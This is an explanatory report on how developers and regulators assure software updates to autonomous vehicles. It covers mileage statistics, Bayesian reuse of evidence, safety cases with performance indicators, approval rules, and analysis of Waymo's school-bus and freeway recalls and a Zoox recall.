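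These results support using several stages, although doing so modestly reduces performance. They are weaker evidence that the process is safe, because the faults that the researchers introduced were of the same four kinds as the checks. Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases in which a skill's behaviour drifted after activation. A developer should rehearse rollback before release and keep the old version on the vehicle. In December 2023 and January 2024, Waymo took over three weeks to update the software on every car, and a rollback that slow would be of little use. Rollback also brings back the fault that the update was meant to fix.

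A canary release limits harm, but it reveals only large problems. Waymo reports that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so 1% of the fleet covers about 40,000. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, put the US rate for human drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, the canary cars would average 0.08 crashes a week. Even if the new version doubled the rate, they would have an 86% chance of going a week without a crash. Developers therefore have to watch for more frequent signs of trouble, such as hard braking or requests for help from remote operators, and extend the release in steps.

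### The mileage problem

How much driving would show that a new version is safe enough? If the chance of a fatal failure in any mile is $p$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, a developer needs enough miles to make this chance at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

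In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate is below this, autonomous cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles.

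When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet reaches 275 million in about 16 months.

But those 16 months of driving must all be on one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that road tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version. A developer who releases a new version every month gathers about 17 million miles on each. With no deaths, those miles show only that the rate is below about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. If every update resets the mileage count, the developer can never show a lower rate this way.

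An update that changes a map label seems too small to justify discarding all the miles driven with the previous version, but counting every one of those miles seems too generous when the update replaces the perception network.

### Letting earlier miles count

Conservative Bayesian inference gives earlier evidence a limited weight. In the ordinary Bayesian method, an assessor states how likely every possible failure rate is before testing, then updates these probabilities with the test results. Few assessors can justify such a complete description. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that a self-driving car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Such confidence might come from a simple, well-verified safety system that backs up the learned parts. The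 method then assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement.

In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly at the target $\varepsilon$ and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate $p$. The odds are 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Miles without a death shift the odds:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}\ge\frac{0.95}{0.05}$$

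The required distance is about 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock require. Starting with only 10% confidence raises it to 476 million miles. The saving therefore comes entirely from the quality of the engineering evidence gathered before the road test.

For an update, the assessor must also state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death:

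| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 5 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 10 months |

With 99% confidence, a month of driving provides almost enough evidence for a monthly release. With 80% confidence, the old miles barely reduce the number of new miles required, which the same formula puts at about 194 million when there are no old miles. The worst case assigns the remaining 20% probability to the old version being nearly perfect and the new one being just above the limit. The old miles are not evidence against this, because a nearly perfect car would also have driven them without a death. Beyond a certain point, more old miles increase the number of new miles required.

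The conclusion therefore depends on where the 99% comes from. To support it from experience alone, a developer would need about 300 consecutive updates that did not make the system worse, which would take 25 years at one update a month. Even if each of 12 updates has only an independent 1% chance of making the system worse, there is an 11% chance that at least one of them does. A high figure may be defensible for an update that changes one well-understood function and provably leaves the rest unchanged, but it is hard to defend for a retrained network like those Li and colleagues studied.

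Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to the same car in a new season. The car has driven through winter without a failure, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. This suggests that earlier driving should not count in full, although the exchange rate of about eight to one depends on the assumed numbers. If the car has also passed 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence that the failure rate is low enough from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. They leave software updates to future work.

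### Proofs, substitute measures and simulation

A formal proof about a network can still apply after retraining if the proved result exceeds the requirement by enough to allow for the change. Suppose the delivery robot must brake at 2 m/s² or more when the gap reaches its limit, and engineers have proved that the network controlling its brakes always commands at least 2.3 m/s² in these situations. If they can also prove that the old and new networks' commands never differ by more than 0.2 m/s² there, the new network always commands at least 2.1 m/s², and the requirement still holds. If the difference may be as large as 0.4 m/s², the guaranteed minimum falls to 1.9 m/s², so the old proof is no longer enough to show that the new network meets the requirement, even if it is in fact safe.

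A tiny change in the weights can sometimes alter the output a lot, so the size of the change doesn't show whether an earlier proof still holds. If a fix is meant to alter the output, engineers need a new proof. Proofs about an unchanged shield or planner usually assume a maximum perception error, so engineers have to measure that error again after retraining the perception network. Formal proof works well for braking but badly for recognising people, because nobody can formally specify that task.

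Substitute measures count events that happen more often than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a lower rate. Real fleets do have injuries, but they can still produce clear results quickly. In Atlanta, Waymo found that its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 94% fewer in which an airbag opened. Both differences were statistically significant after just over 5.4 million miles. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about ten days, so it could gather this kind of evidence for a monthly release.

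A reduction in minor injuries doesn't automatically mean a reduction in deaths. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance the fleet drove in Atlanta. An equally safe fleet would have a 30% chance of having none, so these miles provide little evidence about the worst crashes. A new version might prevent many minor injuries by braking earlier in city traffic, but fail to recognise a person lying in the road. Before using minor crashes as a substitute for severe ones, developers need evidence that the update has not changed the relation between the two.

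The rate at which safety drivers take over is a weaker substitute. Zhao and colleagues consider its trend useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that a particular version may be less reliable even if the general trend is improving.

Developers can test every version over any number of simulated miles. By 2020, Waymo had driven over 10 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on the road. But no amount of simulated driving can reveal a situation that the simulator leaves out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators that are neural networks. How useful a simulator's results are as evidence depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the relevant conditions. If the simulator and the system were trained on the same recordings, they may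 share the same gaps. The simulator can also produce realistic images while getting the physics wrong.

None of these replies replaces 275 million miles of driving for a retrained network, but together they can justify a cautious start. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose that a developer show acceptable expected safety at release, admit that the true risk may be higher, and rely on feedback to reduce the uncertainty quickly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of a release to a conservative forecast of failure-free driving over a limited period.

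Keeping the first stage small limits the harm from a mistake that nobody has yet found. If a new version were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would cause about 0.1 deaths in its first million miles but almost two in a full month of the fleet's driving. A small first stage does not make the mistake easier to find, and the public bears the remaining risk.

### Tests that become harder as the system improves

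A fixed set of tests becomes less useful as the system learns to pass it. Gabor and colleagues therefore propose scenario coevolution, in which developers build the system and its tests in parallel, each against the other. Once the system passes the current tests, people or software search for harder ones, developers train the system on those it fails, and the cycle repeats. Developers keep the old tests to catch regressions.

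For the delivery robot, the first test might have a person stop 3 metres ahead on a dry floor. Once the robot passes this test, someone steps out from behind a bed 2.5 metres ahead, first on a dry floor and then on a wet one. On the wet floor, the robot needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so it can pass only if it learns to approach beds at no more than about 1.8 metres per second, which is a sensible new behaviour. But a search without limits would soon have people appear 30 centimetres away, and the robot could pass only by hardly moving. Developers therefore have to restrict the search to events that can happen and that the robot could reasonably be expected to handle.

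Gabor and colleagues also define "harder" formally. A scenario records the situation, the behaviour, whether the system met its goal, and a score. A new set of tests is at least as hard as an old one if every old scenario has a counterpart that requires the system to meet its goal if the old one did, and that has at least as high a score. The definition compares goals and scores but not situations. A developer could therefore replace difficult night scenes with easy daytime ones where the system scores higher, and the new set would still count as at least as hard. This makes the advice to keep the old tests essential.

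Test results are hard to compare when the tests change. A robot that passes 80% of the tests in March and 80% of harder ones in April has improved, but its score is the same. Developers can track the trend with a second set of tests that stays the same.

The more serious danger is that developers fit the system to its tests, which can happen even if they never train it on them. Suppose 20 candidate versions all have a true accuracy of 95%, and a developer tests each on the same 1,000 cases and picks the best. If their errors are independent, the chosen version will score about 96.3% on average, by luck. The sealed scenarios of Luo and colleagues guarded against this, but not against the limits of the simulator.

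Gabor and colleagues recommend that the tests for the final decision share as little as possible with those used during development, and that developers keep track of what influenced each set. A sealed test set also becomes less reliable with use, because developers fit the system to it a little each time they see its results and change the system in response. With monthly releases, this can happen twelve times a year. Developers therefore need to keep replacing the sealed cases. Recordings made after the training data was finalized are a good source because they can't have influenced the new version.

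## Updating the safety case and getting the change approved

Before a new version enters service, it needs to pass its tests and have a valid safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The old version's safety case may rely on facts that are no longer true.

### What a safety case contains

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the truck notices heavy snow". Evidence consists of facts that people can check, such as test results or measurements. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that bridges the two. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define an assumption as a claim that someone asserts without justification.

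"The truck is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so developers break it into narrower claims, such as "the truck drives safely in snow", until evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend writing down "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. A video of the truck driving through heavy snow as if the road were dry is a reason to think the snow claim is false. If someone finds that all the snow tests were run in daylight, the claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked.

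Safety performance indicators connect the safety case to the system's operation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one claim. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as violated. A claim can also be false when the threshold hasn't been crossed.

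Developers who follow UL 4600 can't rely on lagging indicators alone. These count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, whereas leading indicators give an earlier warning, for example by counting how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly.

### From a missed snowfall to a restriction

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* uses the example of automated trucks that drive between logistics centres on motorways. Their operational design domain excludes heavy snow. If heavy snow begins, a truck should notice and carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. This part of the safety case looks roughly like this:

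- The truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain.
  - It determines the conditions around it correctly.
    - It recognises the type of road.
    - It recognises heavy snow.
  - It concludes correctly that it has left the domain.
  - It then carries out the minimal-risk manoeuvre.

A suitable indicator for the claim about snow is the share of heavy snowfalls that the trucks miss. Suppose the developers allow 5%, and weather stations along the route show that the trucks missed 6 of 60, or 10%, in one month. The claim is then no longer supported.

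The developers then look for claims that depend on it. The two claims above it in the list are the first to lose their support. Tests showing that the truck stops safely on command still support the claim about the manoeuvre, but the command may now never be given.

The most serious consequence, which is not on this list, is that claims about keeping a safe distance also depend on the snow detector, even though snow does not appear in them. The developers measured braking distances and sensor ranges without heavy snow, assuming the truck would stop driving if it fell. A diagram of only claims and sub-claims does not show this dependency, so developers have to record which claims rely on which assumptions.

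The next step is to restrict operation. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds to closing off areas to grounding the whole fleet. Here, the operator could cancel trips whenever the forecast includes heavy snow. This makes the assumption true again, to the extent that the forecast is reliable, and takes minutes rather than months. Meanwhile, engineers look for the cause, improve the detector and test it on snowfalls that its training data did not include. The operator lifts the restriction when the new evidence supports the claim.

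The crossing could also be bad luck. A detector that misses 5% of snowfalls on average would miss 6 or more out of 60 about 8% of the time. A restriction is still sensible because it is easy to reverse, but the engineers shouldn't redesign the detector until they have examined the six cases.

### Finding what a change affects

Developers repeat the same search when the system changes. A claim can stop being true without any visible failure, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists causes such as sensor recalibration, a new payload, different users or an updated cloud service. Small changes may need only targeted regression tests, while a change to a robot's body or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. Lee and colleagues add that developers who build on another company's AI model may not find out when that model changes.

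Software has helped for some time to find the parts of a safety case that a change affects, and *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposed highlighting some of them automatically. But *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that developers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, and that analyses of a change tend to be too pessimistic. Overestimating a change's effects is safer than underestimating them, but a team that has to renew half its evidence after every small fix will release fewer fixes.

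Contracts between components can reduce the new evidence an update needs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that state what a component assumes about its inputs and what its outputs should satisfy. The snow detector's contract might assume a clean lens and require the detector to report heavy snow within 30 seconds, or "unknown" if the lens is dirty. If an updated detector still meets its contract, only the detector itself may need new evidence. The developer still has to show that it meets the contract, which is most of the work for a retrained network.

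### What recent methods automate

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to keep a safety case current. They differ mainly in how much they leave to people.

| Method | What software does | What people still do | How researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument life cycle, in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* | Nothing; it is a process for people | Find causes, adjust thresholds, restructure the argument | One small worked example, which includes the snow detector |
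| Formal verification, by Abeywickrama and colleagues | Reruns a mathematical check and rewrites the matching claims | Build the model, label the claims, link results from a second tool | The design of one inspection robot, not its operation |
| CUBICS, by Herd and colleagues | Updates an estimated failure rate for each situation | Define the situations and decide what each rate permits | 5,000 simulated cycles and a set of street images |

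In the argument life cycle, developers start from a general pattern, adapt it to their system, and maintain the argument after release. When an indicator is violated, they analyze the cause and may then set a new threshold, change the system's safety case, or correct the general pattern that future projects will use. Correcting the pattern is valuable because a claim missing from one truck's safety case is probably missing from others.

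Abeywickrama and colleagues automate the writing of safety-case claims and their evidence. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. A program called PRISM calculates the probability of outcomes such as entering a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plugin reruns PRISM and writes a claim for each property, with PRISM's result as evidence.

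This prevents copying errors, but it also reproduces mistakes in the formulas. The researchers describe one property as a guarantee that a radiation warning always triggers the cautious mode. It reads

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[\,F\,(\mathit{rad}=1 \wedge \mathit{sw}=1)\,]$$

Here $F$ means "eventually", so the formula requires only that the robot will at some point be in cautious mode during a warning. A robot that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second could satisfy it. The researchers also plan monitors that reopen a claim when confidence in it drops, but so far they have built only the part for the design stage.

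CUBICS produced the figures on detecting people in fog. It can also account for uncertainty about which situation the car is in. If the car assigns an 80% probability to dry weather and 20% to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for dry weather and 0.2 to the count for rain. In the simulated test, the estimates converged on the true failure rates of eight situations, which the researchers knew.

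Misclassifying the situation can badly distort detection rates where data are scarce. The detector found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. If the software misclassified just 1% of the clear-day cases as belonging to this group, the count would rise to about 32 of 64, and the apparent detection rate would rise from 23% to 50%. Under Herd and colleagues' formula, uncertainty about fog would fall from 0.083 to 0.03. The wrong rate would therefore look better supported than the right one, although they argue that such mistakes don't lead to overconfidence.

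CUBICS also never discounts old observations, so its estimate can stay high after an update makes the system worse. If a network detects 95% of 10,000 people and the retrained version detects only 80% of the next 1,000, the combined estimate is still 93.6%. A developer would have to start a new count for each version or limit the weight of the old count.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deal with slow reactions of this kind. They studied a detector for traffic cones that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests. Simply adding ten new observations with three failures would lower its success rate from 95.7% to 95.6%, which nobody would notice. Their method instead calculates three numbers from the $r$ successes and $s$ failures in each window of ten camera frames:

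$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The three values are belief that the indicator holds, disbelief that it holds, and uncertainty, and they add up to 1. Successes raise confidence in the claim gradually, while failures immediately turn some belief in the claim into disbelief. With three failures in ten frames, disbelief in the indicator, $d$, is 0.25. If the method then moves a quarter of the belief in the claim to disbelief, as the description suggests, that belief drops from about 0.96 to 0.72.

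In simulated drives, belief fell after violations and recovered slowly, as intended. The definition of success is more questionable, because a frame fails only if the detector misses at least half the nearby cones, and a frame with no cones counts as a success. A long drive on a road without cones would therefore raise confidence in the cone detector. On a real road, the car also wouldn't know which cones it had missed.

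None of these trials involved a fleet in service, so they can't show that the methods make such a fleet safer. This limitation is common in research on running machine learning in production. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic use.

### Can a revised case explain anything?

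After the missed snowfalls, the developers could improve the detector, raise the threshold to 12%, or add a claim that missed snow is harmless because traffic slows down anyway. Each option leaves a coherent safety case with the same conclusion. If developers can always preserve the conclusion in one of these ways, no observation can count against the system, and a regulator can learn nothing from the case.

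A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* cites this review to show what can happen when developers build an argument around the evidence they already have. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Safety case authors who follow UL 4600 also decide for themselves what "safe" means, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out.

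The usual reply is that developers fix the thresholds before they see the results. *R-BED* (2026), an untested proposal for continuously evaluating AI systems, attaches an expiry date and a list of invalidating conditions to the permission to operate. The missed snowfalls could then end the permission to drive in winter, however the developers later explained them.

But the thresholds aren't always fixed. Under the argument life cycle, developers may recalibrate them after a violation, especially soon after launch. This can be legitimate, because early thresholds are partly guesses and violations can happen by chance. A detector that misses 5% of snowfalls on average would exceed the 5% limit in about 35% of checks on 60 snowfalls, because four misses are enough.

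A reasonable rule is to keep the old threshold in force until someone outside the development team approves a new one, on evidence other than the violation itself. The developers should also report later results against both thresholds. If a team has loosened nine thresholds and tightened none, it may be adjusting them to fit the system's results.

Ratiu and colleagues propose additional indicators to check how well the existing ones are working, but have not yet validated these additions. If people are harmed without a warning from any indicator lower in the safety case, the set of indicators was inadequate. If the same indicator crosses its threshold again after a fix, the fix failed. If new violations arrive before the team has analysed the old ones, the team can't keep up and should restrict operation at once.

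Fixed thresholds answer the objection only for what someone chose to measure. The pickup in Phoenix may well have crossed no threshold until a car hit it. After a surprise like that, the developers have to revise the safety case, and they should state which future observation would prove the revision wrong.

### Which changes need a new approval

In the EU, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker may sell it, a procedure called type approval. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needed no federal type approval for the software it installed after the Phoenix collisions. The rules for later changes differ by product:

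| Rules | Changes that need a new approval or assessment | Changes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, for road vehicles | Those that affect something the type approval covers, if the authority finds that the existing approval is not enough | Those that the maker has checked and recorded as having no such effect |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) change control plans, for medical devices | Those outside the authorised plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Those that follow the plan and pass its tests |
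| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and changes of intended purpose | Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | None, unless a law or contract refers to them | All, though the developer still has to update the safety case |

Under Regulation 156, the carmaker first obtains a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its process of managing updates. It then has to assess whether each update affects approved systems. If one does, the authority may extend the approval or ask for more tests. If an installation fails, the car must return to the old version or reach a safe state.

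The regulation defines a software update as a package that brings software to a new version. A retrained network sent to a fleet fits this definition, but a car that learns while driving receives no package. A maker seeking approval for such a car can't assume that its certificate covers the learning.

The UN is still developing rules for automated driving itself. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a draft for automated driving systems in general and submitted it for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring in service. UN vehicle regulations take effect about half a year after adoption, so the new rules would not have been usable by early December 2026 even if adopted in June. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* notes that the EU already requires a safety argument for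 the approval of fully automated vehicles.

The FDA's plans come closest to fixing thresholds in advance. A developer submits a plan with the device that describes the intended changes, how to make and test them, and their risks. For a robot that positions an ultrasound probe, the plan might allow the developer to release a version retrained on images from new hospitals if it finds the organ in at least 97% of 2,000 sealed images. The developer couldn't release a version that reached only 96% under that plan. Changing the plan, including lowering the threshold, generally requires a new submission, as does using the robot for a new medical purpose. The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

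The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to systems that continue to learn. If the provider sets out the possible changes and their effect on performance in the first assessment, those changes don't count as a "substantial modification" and don't require a new assessment. If the Act classes the hospital delivery robot as high-risk, its maker could document that the robot may tune its following gap between 2 and 4 metres. This wouldn't cover a gap of 1.5 metres. It would cover a gap of 2 metres on a wet floor, even though that would be dangerous, so the value of the documentation depends on how well the maker tested the range.

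The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Road vehicles stay largely under EU vehicle law, and legislators have to take the Act's requirements into account when they revise that law.

The two standards describe how developers should do the work that regulators then judge. UL 4600 requires developers to link each indicator's data to the version that produced it, and to consider for every update whether the indicators need to change too. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, treats the safety argument as work that continues throughout the system's life.

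Many approval regimes share the principle that a changed system should be no worse than the existing one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find it in transport safety, in the FDA's test of "substantial equivalence" and in the "proven in use" arguments of ISO 26262. They point out that these frameworks don't specify how much weight to give a judgement that the changed system is no worse, relative to new test results. In practice, assessors tend to accept all the old evidence or none of it.

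## Judging from field incidents whether a fix worked

An update can pass its tests and be approved without solving the problem that prompted it. Incidents on the road should then show whether it worked, but they are easy to misread. For example, a year after Waymo installed a fix meant to stop its robotaxis from driving past stopped school buses, the US regulator was still investigating whether the fix was adequate.

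### The school bus case

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had likely happened before.

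Waymo's engineers had also noticed cars passing school buses more often, and in October they found a cause. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company decided on 30 October not to wait for its next regular release. It installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 school bus violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had given assurances about its software updates, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one of the five, a student was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours, a little over eight hours a day, and Waymo declined. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December,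 for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

The five late violations were weak evidence against the fix, because any of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. All 19 violations happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the last cars did not receive the update until 17 November. Waymo's assurance of 5 November was also too early, because the update had not yet reached every car.

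Later violations are better evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo tested two cars with seven of the district's buses for four hours in December, after which the district recorded "another two or three violations". Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin total had reached 23 by 23 January. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". This is a little unfair because it compares one ticketed driver with a whole fleet.

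On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's notice, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. A recall query can lead to a new recall, but it is not a finding that a fix failed.

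### What Waymo fixed, and what remains unexplained

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to make room. The feature had not been known to cause this problem before. Tests of the prediction software alone could easily have missed this regression, because the harm came from how the older feature used the new predictions. The fix gives waiting for the bus priority over making room.

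Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour. Austin alone recorded 19 violations in roughly the same period, so at least seven of those violations had another cause or are missing from Waymo's count.

A violation on 12 January 2026 certainly involved something else, a remote agent's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

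The November fix could not have prevented this wrong answer. It may have fully corrected the faulty priority rule, but Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses. That broader problem is the right one to consider when deciding whether children are safe, and the narrower problem of the faulty rule when deciding what to repair next. No one has published the causes of most of the later incidents.

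### Why "most came after the fix" does not settle it

The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Waymo finished the update 13 weeks after Austin's school year began, and NHTSA opened its query almost 51 weeks after that. The fleet's weekly mileage also rose from two million to over four million. If the fleet had driven the higher weekly mileage for the whole period after the fix and the incident rate per mile had stayed the same, about 89% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the actual share after the fix were 60%, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 80%.

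That calculation assumes that NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026. Waymo's answers to the agency's questions were due on 20 January. If the count mostly ended then, the later period was only nine weeks and included the Christmas holidays. A majority of the incidents in those nine weeks would be strong evidence that the fix had failed.

The public figures are also inconclusive. Nineteen of Austin's 23 incidents by late January happened before the update was complete, so the majority NHTSA cites presumably includes later incidents or some from Waymo's own records.

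Miles driven are also a poor denominator, because a car can cover many miles at night without meeting a school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and how Waymo had learned of the incident. Those answers would allow a proper comparison, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published them.

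Waymo's reply has the same weakness as the agency's statement. "No citations since March" is a count without a denominator, and the period includes the summer holidays. Citations also miss some incidents, including the first one that Waymo traced to the faulty behaviour.

The two statements are compatible, because many of the incidents may have happened between November and March, before later changes reduced their number. In that case, the November fix was not enough, but those changes may have been.

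### A before-and-after calculation

Suppose a company has counted every encounter with a stopped school bus. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Period | Encounters | Illegal passes | Passes per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the faulty release | 20,000 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Faulty release | 10,000 | 20 | 2.0 |
| After the fix | 60,000 | 30 | 0.5 |

Most of the passes, 30 out of 54, came after the fix. Yet the rate fell to a quarter of what it had been under the faulty release:

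$$\frac{30/60{,}000}{20/10{,}000}=0.25$$

With counts this small, chance matters. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$0.25\times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/20+1/30}}$$

which runs from 0.14 to 0.44. The fix therefore cut the rate by somewhere between 56% and 86%.

The rate after the fix is 2.5 times the rate before the faulty release, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.1. The fix clearly helped, but the data can't show whether the cars are as good as they were before that release or several times worse. This comparison would also help answer Koopman's question, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, of whether Waymo's incidents were new or had been happening all along without the company catching them.

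Sorting incidents by cause can change the conclusion again. Suppose the software fault caused all 20 passes under the faulty release, but remote agents' wrong answers caused 27 of the 30 later ones. The fix would then have cut the rate of passes from the software fault by 97.5%, and the company should work on remote assistance next.

The same formula gives a rough result for Austin, with school weeks substituted for the unknown number of encounters. The district recorded 19 violations in the 13 weeks before the update was complete and apparently four in the nine and a half weeks after it. If holidays took up three of those later weeks, the weekly rate fell to about 0.41 of its earlier level, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.2. This suggests an improvement but doesn't prove one, and the number of Waymo cars in Austin may have changed.

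These intervals assume that incidents are independent. They are too narrow if one unusual bus stop catches several cars on the same morning.

### Closed freeways and smoke

Waymo's freeway recall shows how strongly incidents can cluster. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars noticed and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

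Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The April measures had evidently not covered this. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. As with the school buses, part of the problem was how the software weighed two reasonable goals against each other.

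Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had only one event to learn from. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car braked hard, stopped, and reversed out with remote guidance. Zoox reviewed its records and found no similar event, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

| Problem | How it came to light | Restriction during the repair | New software on all cars | Recurrence |
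|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (Waymo) | Waymo's monitoring, a media report and the school district | None at school bus hours | 56 days after the first event Waymo identified | Yes, at least once from a different cause |
| Freeway construction (Waymo) | The filing does not explain | Freeway driving, twice | 79 days after the first reported event | Yes, after the first measures |
| Smoke (Zoox) | A single event | Extra measures to avoid fire scenes | 25 days after the event | The filing came too early to show |

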